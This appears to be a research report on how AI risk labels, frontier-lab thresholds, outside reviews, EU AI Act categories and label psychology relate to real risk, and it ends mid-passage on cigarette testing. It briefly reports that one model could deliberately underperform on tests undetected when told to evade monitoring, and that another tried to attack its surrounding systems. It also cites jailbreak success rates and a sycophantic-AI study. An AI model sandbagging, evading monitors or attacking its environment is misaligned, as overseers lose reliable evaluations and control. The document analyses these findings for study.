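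OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. It can then commission slower studies, such as attacks by experts or laboratory trials. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results using what the company calls "holistic judgment". If the automated scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude, without the slower studies, that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

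The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who set the level therefore work for the company that wants to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests, so readers can't work out what score would trigger a decision. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

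GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in hacking. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the evidence:

1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
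2. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unknown flaws.
3. In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

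The third step is the strongest evidence because it comes closest to the ability described in the threshold. But the threshold concerns "many" well-defended critical systems, and the examples that OpenAI describes involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI relied on judgement to decide whether this evidence met the threshold, and it chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, despite the Critical rating. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test measured whether models would attack the systems around them when a task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

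These figures are also rates in tests. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including filters, monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. But it assigned a level only to Astra's capability, not to the remaining risk. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, estimates the probability of severe harm or says what probability would be acceptable.

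The release also tested the framework itself. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It did pause some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it did so to make its training systems more secure after the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and described its safeguards for Astra in *Path to Astra* before it had published a new framework.

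In the *Safety overview*, OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This would weaken a finding that a similar model was below a threshold, but it doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming.

### Thresholds and risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes whether its models have crossed a threshold and, in its risk reports, how large it considers the risk of catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the report's ratings for four kinds of threat, none higher than "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI system might act against its developer's intentions, had risen from "very low" to "low".

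Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content. The models' abilities were the same, but Anthropic changed the rating because a safeguard had been weaker than it thought. A risk level should reflect such a discovery, whereas a benchmark score for the model alone would not have changed.

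The report also rated the risk from AI that automates research and development. Models scored close to the maximum on the best task-based tests for this, so the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic needed other evidence, including estimates of how fast its own research was moving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in the company's July 2026 policy. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. A benchmark score cannot determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because someone has to estimate the old rate, the new rate and AI's share of the difference.

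Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how hard it is to conclude that a model has *not* reached a threshold. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, and it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

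That doubt matters because this kind of finding is harder to support than OpenAI's finding about Astra. A few working attacks can show that a model can hack well-defended systems. To show that a model can't help design a novel weapon, testers have to rely on failures, and the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. They also can't check a design by building the weapon. Tests of known methods are safer and easier to mark, but their results are only indirect evidence about invention. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed that even good answers may not help novices do the practical work.

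A model that hasn't crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons, may still be able to help with known ones, so staying below that threshold doesn't mean the risk is low. The risk then depends on the safeguards, who gets access and what else an attacker needs.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version defines the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as help to attackers that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because this definition includes likelihood and severity, a test of scientific knowledge alone can't show that a model has reached the level.

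Google DeepMind uses "early warning" evaluations with a separate alert threshold. An alert means that a model may be close to a critical level, and leads to further assessment and a plan for safeguards. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an alert, and Google took precautions while it continued assessing the model. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case before release, and its internal governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

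All three companies use benchmarks as a warning and rely on other evidence and judgement for the final decision. This is more defensible than reading the risk level directly from a score, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to reproduce, because two committees could reach different conclusions from the same results.

### What an outside reviewer can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's statements about risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support this. METR was criticising the argument, so the risk could still be very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

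In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold gives warning that AI is speeding up research, which could create dangers later, while the risk rating concerns the models Anthropic had at the time.

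The review also revealed that a report's wording can hide how close an estimate is to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was also below the threshold of two, but only just. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

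Anthropic gave METR extensive access to non-public data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The public therefore has a second opinion on the "low" rating, which is better than the company's word alone, but other scientists can't check the reasoning for themselves.

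A lighter review gives less assurance. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they are unlikely to discover that a test result is wrong or missing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld, but says his favourable view assumes that the company didn't leave out the worst.

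Later events support METR's view that Anthropic was at least close to the threshold. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not because of what it had observed in current models.

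OpenAI is also giving outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot's value to the public will depend partly on how much of the evidence the assessors can publish.

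### What "high-risk" means in EU law

The EU AI Act defines risk much as engineers do, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But classifying a particular product does not require calculating either, because legislators judged the risk of whole categories of use in advance.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety check under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking exams. A system that ranks job applicants is on this list regardless of its scores on safety benchmarks.

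Systems with a listed use are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption depends on what a system does and how much it influences decisions. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

Test results matter more after a system has been classified. Providers have to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. They have to set the thresholds in advance and state how accurate the systems are. A benchmark can help show that a system meets these requirements, but a good result doesn't take it out of the high-risk category.

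Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### "Systemic risk" and the Code of Practice

The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also consider other criteria, such as the model's size, number of users and benchmark results.

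Here benchmarks help determine the legal category, but as evidence of what a model can do. A high score on a reasoning test can count towards a finding of systemic risk, and a low violation rate on a safety test doesn't offset that score. A provider may still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The standard is partly relative, like AILuminate's grades, because it depends on what the most advanced models can do.

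The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For models with systemic risk, the duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, and reporting serious incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security asks for much more than a score:

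- **Risk modelling:** companies work out how a model could lead to each systemic risk they have identified.
- **Risk estimation:** they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using test results together with other information, such as records of incidents.
- **Risk tiers:** they define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They also allow a safety margin for errors and future changes.
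- **Valid evaluations:** they make sure that their tests have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity concerns whether the results hold outside the test.

The Code comes closer than any of the benchmarks in this report to requiring the full argument for a risk level. Its methods resemble SaferAI's risk models. Companies must define the tiers by capabilities, but they can choose whether to add risk estimates, and those estimates can be words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. A company could therefore follow the Code and still publish a level that outsiders can't compare with another company's.

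Laws and company frameworks also set different thresholds for catastrophic harm. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI uses "systemic" to cover both systemic risks under the EU Act and catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Californian definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall far below the threshold for "severe" harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A model that poses no "severe" risk under OpenAI's framework could therefore still pose a "catastrophic" one under California law.

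### NIST on what measurement can show

In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in use, and that being unable to measure a risk properly doesn't mean the risk is high or low. It advises organisations to document the risks they can't measure and how far their results apply beyond the test conditions.

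NIST leaves the question of how much risk is tolerable to organisations, their sectors and the law, because the answer depends on how the AI is used.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a supplement for systems that produce text, images and other content, warns that laboratory tests and benchmark datasets may not predict real-world effects well, and that passing an exam designed for people does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable. It recommends adding structured feedback from the public and tests under realistic conditions.

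### How a label could be mistaken for a legal category

A buyer may now meet several similar labels that answer different questions.

| Label | Who decides | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" risk in MLCommons' trial benchmark of April 2024 | Benchmark publisher | A violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| "Low" risk in Anthropic's risk reports | Developer | Judgement about the chance of a catastrophe |
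| "Critical" in OpenAI's framework | Developer | What a model can do in one area |
| "High-risk" AI system | EU legislators | The intended use |
| Model with "systemic risk" | EU law and the Commission | Capabilities, reach and the amount of computation used in training |

Journalists sometimes confuse a model's capability with its risk. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity *risk* threshold, although OpenAI had applied the word to the model's capability. The difference matters because OpenAI released Astra on the grounds that safeguards had reduced the risk.

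A recruitment firm might buy a chatbot with a "low risk" benchmark label and use it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the EU Act. Once the rules apply, the firm will have to tell applicants that it is using the chatbot, monitor how the system works and assign trained people to oversee it. A manager who mistakes the label for a legal classification might do none of this. The mistake is easier to make because the Commission also describes the Act in terms of risk levels, the lowest of which is "minimal risk".

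An official could make the opposite mistake and assume that a chatbot is high-risk under the Act because a benchmark labels it "high risk" for often producing insults. If a supermarket uses the chatbot only to suggest recipes, it isn't a high-risk system under the Act, though the insults may still be a good reason not to buy it.

The marketplace assistant from the first section could change risk category even if its test results stayed the same. If it only answers shoppers' questions, its use is not on the Act's list, though the marketplace must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. If it also decides which shoppers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use is high-risk. A credit-scoring system that profiles borrowers can never qualify for the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. But a supplier might cite a "low" label from AILuminate's planned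 risk labels as proof that its system qualifies, unless MLCommons makes clear that the label has no bearing on the Act's classification.

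## How do buyers and the public read risk labels and quality labels?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some people see an AI system's safety result labelled "low risk" and others see it labelled "very good". The nearest evidence comes from interviews with people who use AI benchmarks, experiments on trust labels for AI products, and older research on probability words, food labels and ratings of violent offenders. Readers in these studies attach very different numbers to the same word, and favourable wording improves their opinion of a product. It is much less clear whether a buyer would take fewer precautions after reading "low risk" than after reading "very good".

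### How people who work with AI use benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, mostly researchers, product developers and policy analysts. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as showing how good a model was in absolute terms. Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a software developer had never seen a company decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark.

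Academics were often satisfied if a new model beat an old one, and one interviewee said a paper would not get published unless its method beat the benchmark. People working on products and policy wanted to know whether the better model was good enough. One policy researcher said that comparing models is feasible, but assessing a model's absolute risk is much harder because people use models in ways a benchmark does not cover. A scientist who develops safety benchmarks said they got "very nervous" when colleagues wanted to launch a product because of a benchmark result.

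These readers seem to understand the difference between a comparison and a risk estimate. But people may describe themselves in interviews as more careful than they are, and other parts of the interviews suggest that scores sometimes settle decisions. Hardy and colleagues tagged 10 passages about decisions based directly on a benchmark result, 14 about results that influenced a decision, and 2 about results that had no influence. The interviewees also knew far more about benchmarks than the managers and other non-specialists for whom MLCommons is planning its risk label.

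### What labels do to people's opinions of AI

A certificate can make people more willing to use an AI system. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first two, people imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant.

Among 128 people in the first experiment, the label raised the intention to use an AI system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points, and one that listed seven criteria for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. Both recruited people through social media and direct messages. In the third, with 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, the label raised it by only about half a point. Whether the system judged job applications or recommended music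 made no significant difference. Seeing a certified system also made people less willing to trust and use an uncertified one.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that an expert panel at a specialist foundation had checked the system. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses another explanation, that labels make more difference for moderately trustworthy systems than for those at either extreme.

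Graded labels are closer to what safety benchmarks publish. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most carried a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. When a product had a higher grade, people trusted and accepted it more, were more inclined to use it and were willing to pay more for it.

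Participants knew that the grade reflected seven criteria from the European Commission. But Pfeuffer deliberately withheld the thresholds and the method of combining the criteria, and assigned the grades at random. A grade can therefore strongly influence readers who have no way of knowing what it takes to earn it.

Participants rated unlabeled products about the same as those with the intermediate grade. If labels are voluntary, a company whose system would earn the lowest grade may therefore do better by leaving it ungraded. Pfeuffer argues that the law should require graded labels, partly because people otherwise assume a middling level of trustworthiness without evidence.

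Labels may change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A notice that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the system and their view of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

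The closest experiment on wording is *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024). Both labels describe quality favourably, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a statement about risk.

### Readers attach different numbers to the same word

People disagree widely about what probability words mean. According to Juanchich (2020), some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance, while others take it to mean 50%.

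Verma, Howgego and Padma describe a 2014 study of how people interpret the phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to express probability. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries read the phrases and judged the lowest and highest probability that each one could mean. A randomly chosen group saw only the words, such as "very likely", while the others also saw the intended probability in brackets, such as "more than 90 per cent".

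FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. Printing the numerical meanings beside the words raised this to 40%, so most people still misread the phrases.

People tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* similarly found that people who read only a verbal description gave higher and less accurate estimates of the likelihood of side effects than people who also saw numbers. The difference was larger for rare side effects.

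These findings suggest that "low risk" doesn't always reassure people too much, since a reader might imagine a larger risk than the publisher had in mind. But the IPCC and the cancer researchers could compare people's estimates with probabilities, whereas a safety benchmark has only a violation rate. Printing that rate beside the label, as in "low risk (0.1%)", could mislead readers more than the label alone, because they might take 0.1% to be the probability of harm.

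Professionals disagree about risk words too. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (2008), Hilton, Carter and colleagues surveyed 60 forensic clinicians, whose work includes assessing violent offenders, and found that they disagreed about how to interpret terms such as "high risk".

Fixed thresholds give a risk label a definite meaning, but readers may still use the label in their own way. FoVOx, a tool for assessing psychiatric patients, estimates the chance of violent reoffending within two years. Below 5% counts as low risk, 5–20% as medium and above 20% as high. In *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*, clinicians gave their own ratings for 99 of the patients scored with FoVOx. The clinicians rated 26 patients low risk and FoVOx rated 17 low risk, but only eight patients were in both groups.

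The clinicians and the tool agreed on whether a patient was low risk in 73% of cases, but given how many patients each rated low, they would have agreed in about 66% of cases by chance. The clinicians may have judged the patients differently from the tool, or they may have meant something different by "low", and the ratings alone don't show which.

### Is "low risk" the more flattering label?

Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, asked consumers to rate ground beef described as either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The two descriptions mean the same thing, but people gave the "lean" beef better ratings. Coglode's *Framing* reports that 96 people took part and rated the beef out of seven. The difference shrank after people tasted the beef.

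A company reporting a benchmark result can likewise say that its chatbot followed the rules in 99% of responses or that it broke them in 1%. The first version will probably make a better impression.

The beef experiment suggests, however, that on wording alone "very good" should get better ratings than "low risk". "Very good" refers to something desirable, as "lean" does, while "low risk" refers to something undesirable, as "fat" does, even though it means there is little of it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the common suspicion that "low risk" flatters a product more.

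The two descriptions of beef were equivalent, but "low risk" and "very good" are not. "Low risk" is a claim about future harm, so someone who believes it has a reason to drop a precaution. "Very good" gives a weaker reason, because a product can be very good compared with its rivals and still need close supervision. The effects of favourable wording and of the stronger claim may therefore work in opposite directions, and existing research does not show which is larger.

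Wording can also affect how well supported a claim seems. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". The wording of an AI label might likewise change how strong readers think the evidence is, even when the evidence is the same.

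The form of a label also affects how people respond to it. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people the same data security and privacy grades, either as text or as a graphic. The text labels produced more trust and less anxiety, but people were willing to pay more for better grades with the graphic labels.

### Do grades spread, and do readers notice when they are relative?

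A good grade for one quality of a product may improve people's opinion of its other qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a good overall safety grade could lead buyers to think a chatbot is also accurate. The evidence on AI labels is mixed.

The 2025 experiment comes closest to testing security labels for connected devices. A better grade for data security and privacy raised people's trust in a smart fridge or voice assistant and lowered their anxiety about it. This could be a halo effect or a reasonable response from someone whose main worry about such devices is what happens to their data.

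Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment included a clearer test, which measured whether a product's grade changed people's opinion of the brand and found evidence that it did not. But participants had seen each brand with its product only once, and Pfeuffer notes that this kind of association usually takes repeated exposure.

Both experiments took their design partly from the Nutri-Score, which grades foods from A to E in several European countries. Like a benchmark grade, the Nutri-Score leaves out exposure, because it describes a fixed amount of food, usually 100 grams, regardless of how much a person eats.

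Food grades can also correct a false impression. Pfeuffer cites evidence that the Nutri-Score can help protect shoppers from the influence of advertising claims. The 2026 experiment was meant to test whether labels do the same for AI products, but it could not because its advertising slogans had no effect even on products without a label.

No experiment described here tested whether readers treat a relative grade as an absolute one. The nearest evidence is from Hilton and colleagues, who found that the words clinicians used to rate the risk of one group of violent offenders depended partly on the group they were comparing it with. A buyer who sees one "very good" chatbot in a list of poor ones could similarly mistake it for a safe one, when it is only safer than the others listed.

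An engineer interviewed by Hardy and colleagues compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health. Buyers who see only a grade may not know to make this distinction.

### Are professional buyers better readers?

Professional buyers probably have as much trouble with vague words as other people do. The clinicians disagreed about "high risk" even though it is a term from their own profession, and software buyers have less experience with AI risk labels than clinicians have with theirs. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* also notes that professionals may interpret the same label very differently, and that similar tools for assessing sexual offenders may place the same person in different categories.

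Favourable wording may influence professional buyers less, because they can try a product before buying it. In one experiment, tasting beef reduced the effect of its description. But a trial is less useful when failures are rare. If a chatbot gives violating answers to 1% of fraud prompts, a buyer who tries ten such prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

Detailed figures can mislead professionals as well. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which performed as well as its measured accuracy had suggested. The accuracy figures came from comparing the tools' answers with experts' labels, which turned out to be a poor guide to how useful the tools were.

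Knowing more about AI may not make people less susceptible to labels. In Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy more highly reacted *more* strongly to the grades, giving better ratings to products with a high grade and worse ratings to products with a low one. This finding was exploratory, and it may partly have arisen because some people's ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale. People may also overestimate their own AI literacy.

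In Hilton and colleagues' study, adding words to a numerical probability made no difference to clinicians' decisions. The decisions were hypothetical and the sample was small, so the study may have missed an effect. But the result suggests that a label matters less when readers already have a probability they can use.

None of these experiments studied an organisation buying AI. A company's lawyers, security staff and managers may check one another's conclusions, or a manager may read "low risk" on a summary sheet and never ask to see the test. Research on individuals cannot show which is more common.

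### The case for labels

Raw figures are also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how people score on the same test. An AI engineer told Hardy and colleagues about models that score 70–80% on a legal benchmark. A user might not know whether to rely on them or wait for a score of 95% or more, but 70% is a good result if people score only 60%.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceive percentages and frequencies differently, then compared four ways of writing the same risk: "x in 1000", "x in 100", "x%" and "1 in x". A benchmark publisher that replaced labels with the violation rate would still have to choose between "1%" and "10 in 1,000".

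Labels can also prompt people to act. In *Message Delivery Strategy Influences Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity*, people learned the risk of an infection in one of four formats and decided whether to follow a protective measure:

| How people saw the risk | Share who followed the measure |
|---|---|
| A number | 58.1% |
| A number on a graded gauge | 67.2% |
| A phrase | 67.5% |
| A phrase on a graded gauge | 71.7% |

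The difference between a number and a phrase could be due to chance (P = 0.059), but the difference between a number and a phrase shown on a gauge almost certainly was not. The size of the risk had a much larger effect than the format, with 26.3% of people following the measure when the risk of infection was 1% and 94.3% when it was 25%. These results show that words and gauges can lead people to take a stated risk more seriously, though more caution is not always better, since precautions take time and money.

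Readers also want labels. According to *Improving Our Risk Communication*, practitioners who assess offenders overwhelmingly prefer terms such as low, moderate and high, even though they agree little about what the terms mean. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advice considered certification or similar credentials very important when choosing an adviser. But people can want a label without understanding it. Among the seals Wischnewski and colleagues tested, participants most wanted the "verification" seals, which they understood least.

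One remedy is for a field to agree on the levels. *Improving Our Risk Communication* applies five standard levels to a tool for predicting reoffending, so that each word means the same thing across assessments. This is possible because researchers can follow offenders and count how many commit another crime. AI benchmark publishers could also agree on words for risk levels, but they have no comparable record of harm on which to base them.

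Another remedy is to give both a word and a number. The researchers who tested the IPCC's wording recommended this, according to Fordham University, partly because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. Clinicians in *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)* typically used both a category and a percentage. Several found the percentage more informative, and one pointed out that the low and moderate categories are "just one jump" apart, which hides how much two patients differ. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* warns that broad bands make estimates less precise.

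An AI benchmark score should come with an explanation of what it counts. "Very good: 1% of test responses broke the rules, half the rate of the reference system" gives readers a simple grade and the evidence behind it, and shows that the grade is relative. With "Low risk: 1%", readers have to guess which event has a 1% chance of happening.

### An experiment to compare the labels

A randomised experiment could show whether the choice between a risk label and a quality label affects what people do. Every participant would read about the same marketplace assistant, which gave violating answers to 10 of 1,000 fraud prompts in a benchmark. Chance would decide how each person saw this result:

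| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Risk label | "Low risk", the second-best of five levels from very low to very high |
| Quality label | "Very good", the second-best of five levels from excellent to poor |
| Plain rate | "10 of 1,000 test responses broke the rules" |

A study comparing a risk label with a quality label needs to use labels at the same position on their scales and show participants the whole scale. MLCommons' labels would not make a fair comparison, because "low" was the best of five risk levels in its trial version, while "Very Good" is the second-best grade in AILuminate. Food researchers use a similar method to separate the effect of a product's description from the effect of the product itself. For example, Harr, Beyer and colleagues asked consumers to rate ground beef from a single source, but varied the information they gave about its fat content, cut and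 price.

Half of each group would read that the marketplace receives 1,000 fraudulent requests a year, and the other half would read that it receives 10,000. If the larger number made estimates about ten times as high among readers of the plain rate but barely changed them among readers of "low risk", that would suggest that readers of "low risk" think the label already takes exposure into account.

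The researchers would measure three outcomes:

- **Estimated harm:** participants estimate the number of harmful answers in a year and the money that buyers will lose because of them. They can also answer "can't tell". For the losses, this is the correct answer in every group, because nobody has told them how much damage a harmful answer does.
- **Willingness to deploy:** participants choose whether to launch the assistant now, test it further or reject it.
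- **Precautions:** participants get a small sum of real money, which they can keep or spend on human moderators and a fraud filter. They lose part of what they keep if a simulated year produces too many scams.

Trust ratings would not be a good substitute for the last two. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that shows people warnings while they use chatbots. Ratings of overall trust did not change measurably from the first week to the second, when the warnings appeared. Yet of the 32 people whose own rating stayed the same, 19 described becoming more cautious or critical. By contrast, the warnings about sycophancy changed people's ratings but had little effect on their behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on chatbots for health information, measures general trust separately from people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

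The experiment would need about 700 people per description, or 2,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two descriptions. The sycophancy study treated that as the smallest effect worth finding. It would be hard to recruit that many people who buy software for a living. With 100 professionals per description, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Researchers could run the full experiment with members of the public and a smaller one with professionals, to check for large differences between the two groups.

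Some participants could also try the assistant before deciding. If this reduced the effect of the labels, as tasting did with the beef, the researchers would need to check whether those participants had learned anything useful. Most short trials would show no violations, so participants might get false confidence from the trial instead of from the label.

If readers of "low risk" spent less on moderators than readers of "very good", the risk label would itself be dangerous, because it would weaken precautions without evidence that they were unnecessary. If both groups spent the same, the only objection to the risk label would be that its claim might not be justified. Readers of "low risk" might even spend more, because the word "risk" reminds them that something could go wrong. The marketplace would then be less protected with the quality label, even though that label claims less.

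## Did test-based labels for cigarettes, cars and software flaws track real risk?

Cars with better crash-test ratings protect people better on the road. "Light" cigarettes scored well on machine tests but gave smokers almost as much nicotine as other cigarettes. Severity scores for software flaws are a poor guide to which flaws criminals will use, though a newer score predicts this much better. Unlike AI safety labels, these three kinds of label have decades of evidence about what happened after people began to rely on them.

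### Cigarettes: a machine that didn't smoke like a person

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told cigarette companies they could advertise tar and nicotine figures from a standard test. In the test, a machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (Monograph 13, 2001) traces these settings to tobacco industry researchers who chose them arbitrarily in the 1930s.

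The FTC wanted uniform figures so that smokers could compare brands, as it explained in the Federal Register (2008). It never meant the machine to imitate a person. Most public health officials believed at the time that less tar would mean less lung cancer. The FTC allowed only factual statements of the yields, which could not claim or imply that a cigarette was less harmful.

Companies called cigarettes "light" if they yielded roughly 7 to 15 milligrams of tar and "ultra-light" if they yielded less, though the FTC never defined or approved these terms. Between 1968 and 1997, the average tar yield of cigarettes sold in the United States fell by 44%, from 21.6 to 12.0 milligrams.

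The main way to lower the yield was to put tiny holes in the filter, so that each puff contained more air and less smoke. But smokers are addicted to nicotine, and they adjusted their smoking to get their usual dose. If a share *d* of each puff is air from the holes, a smoker who used to take puffs of volume V can get the same amount of smoke with puffs of

V ÷ (1 − d)

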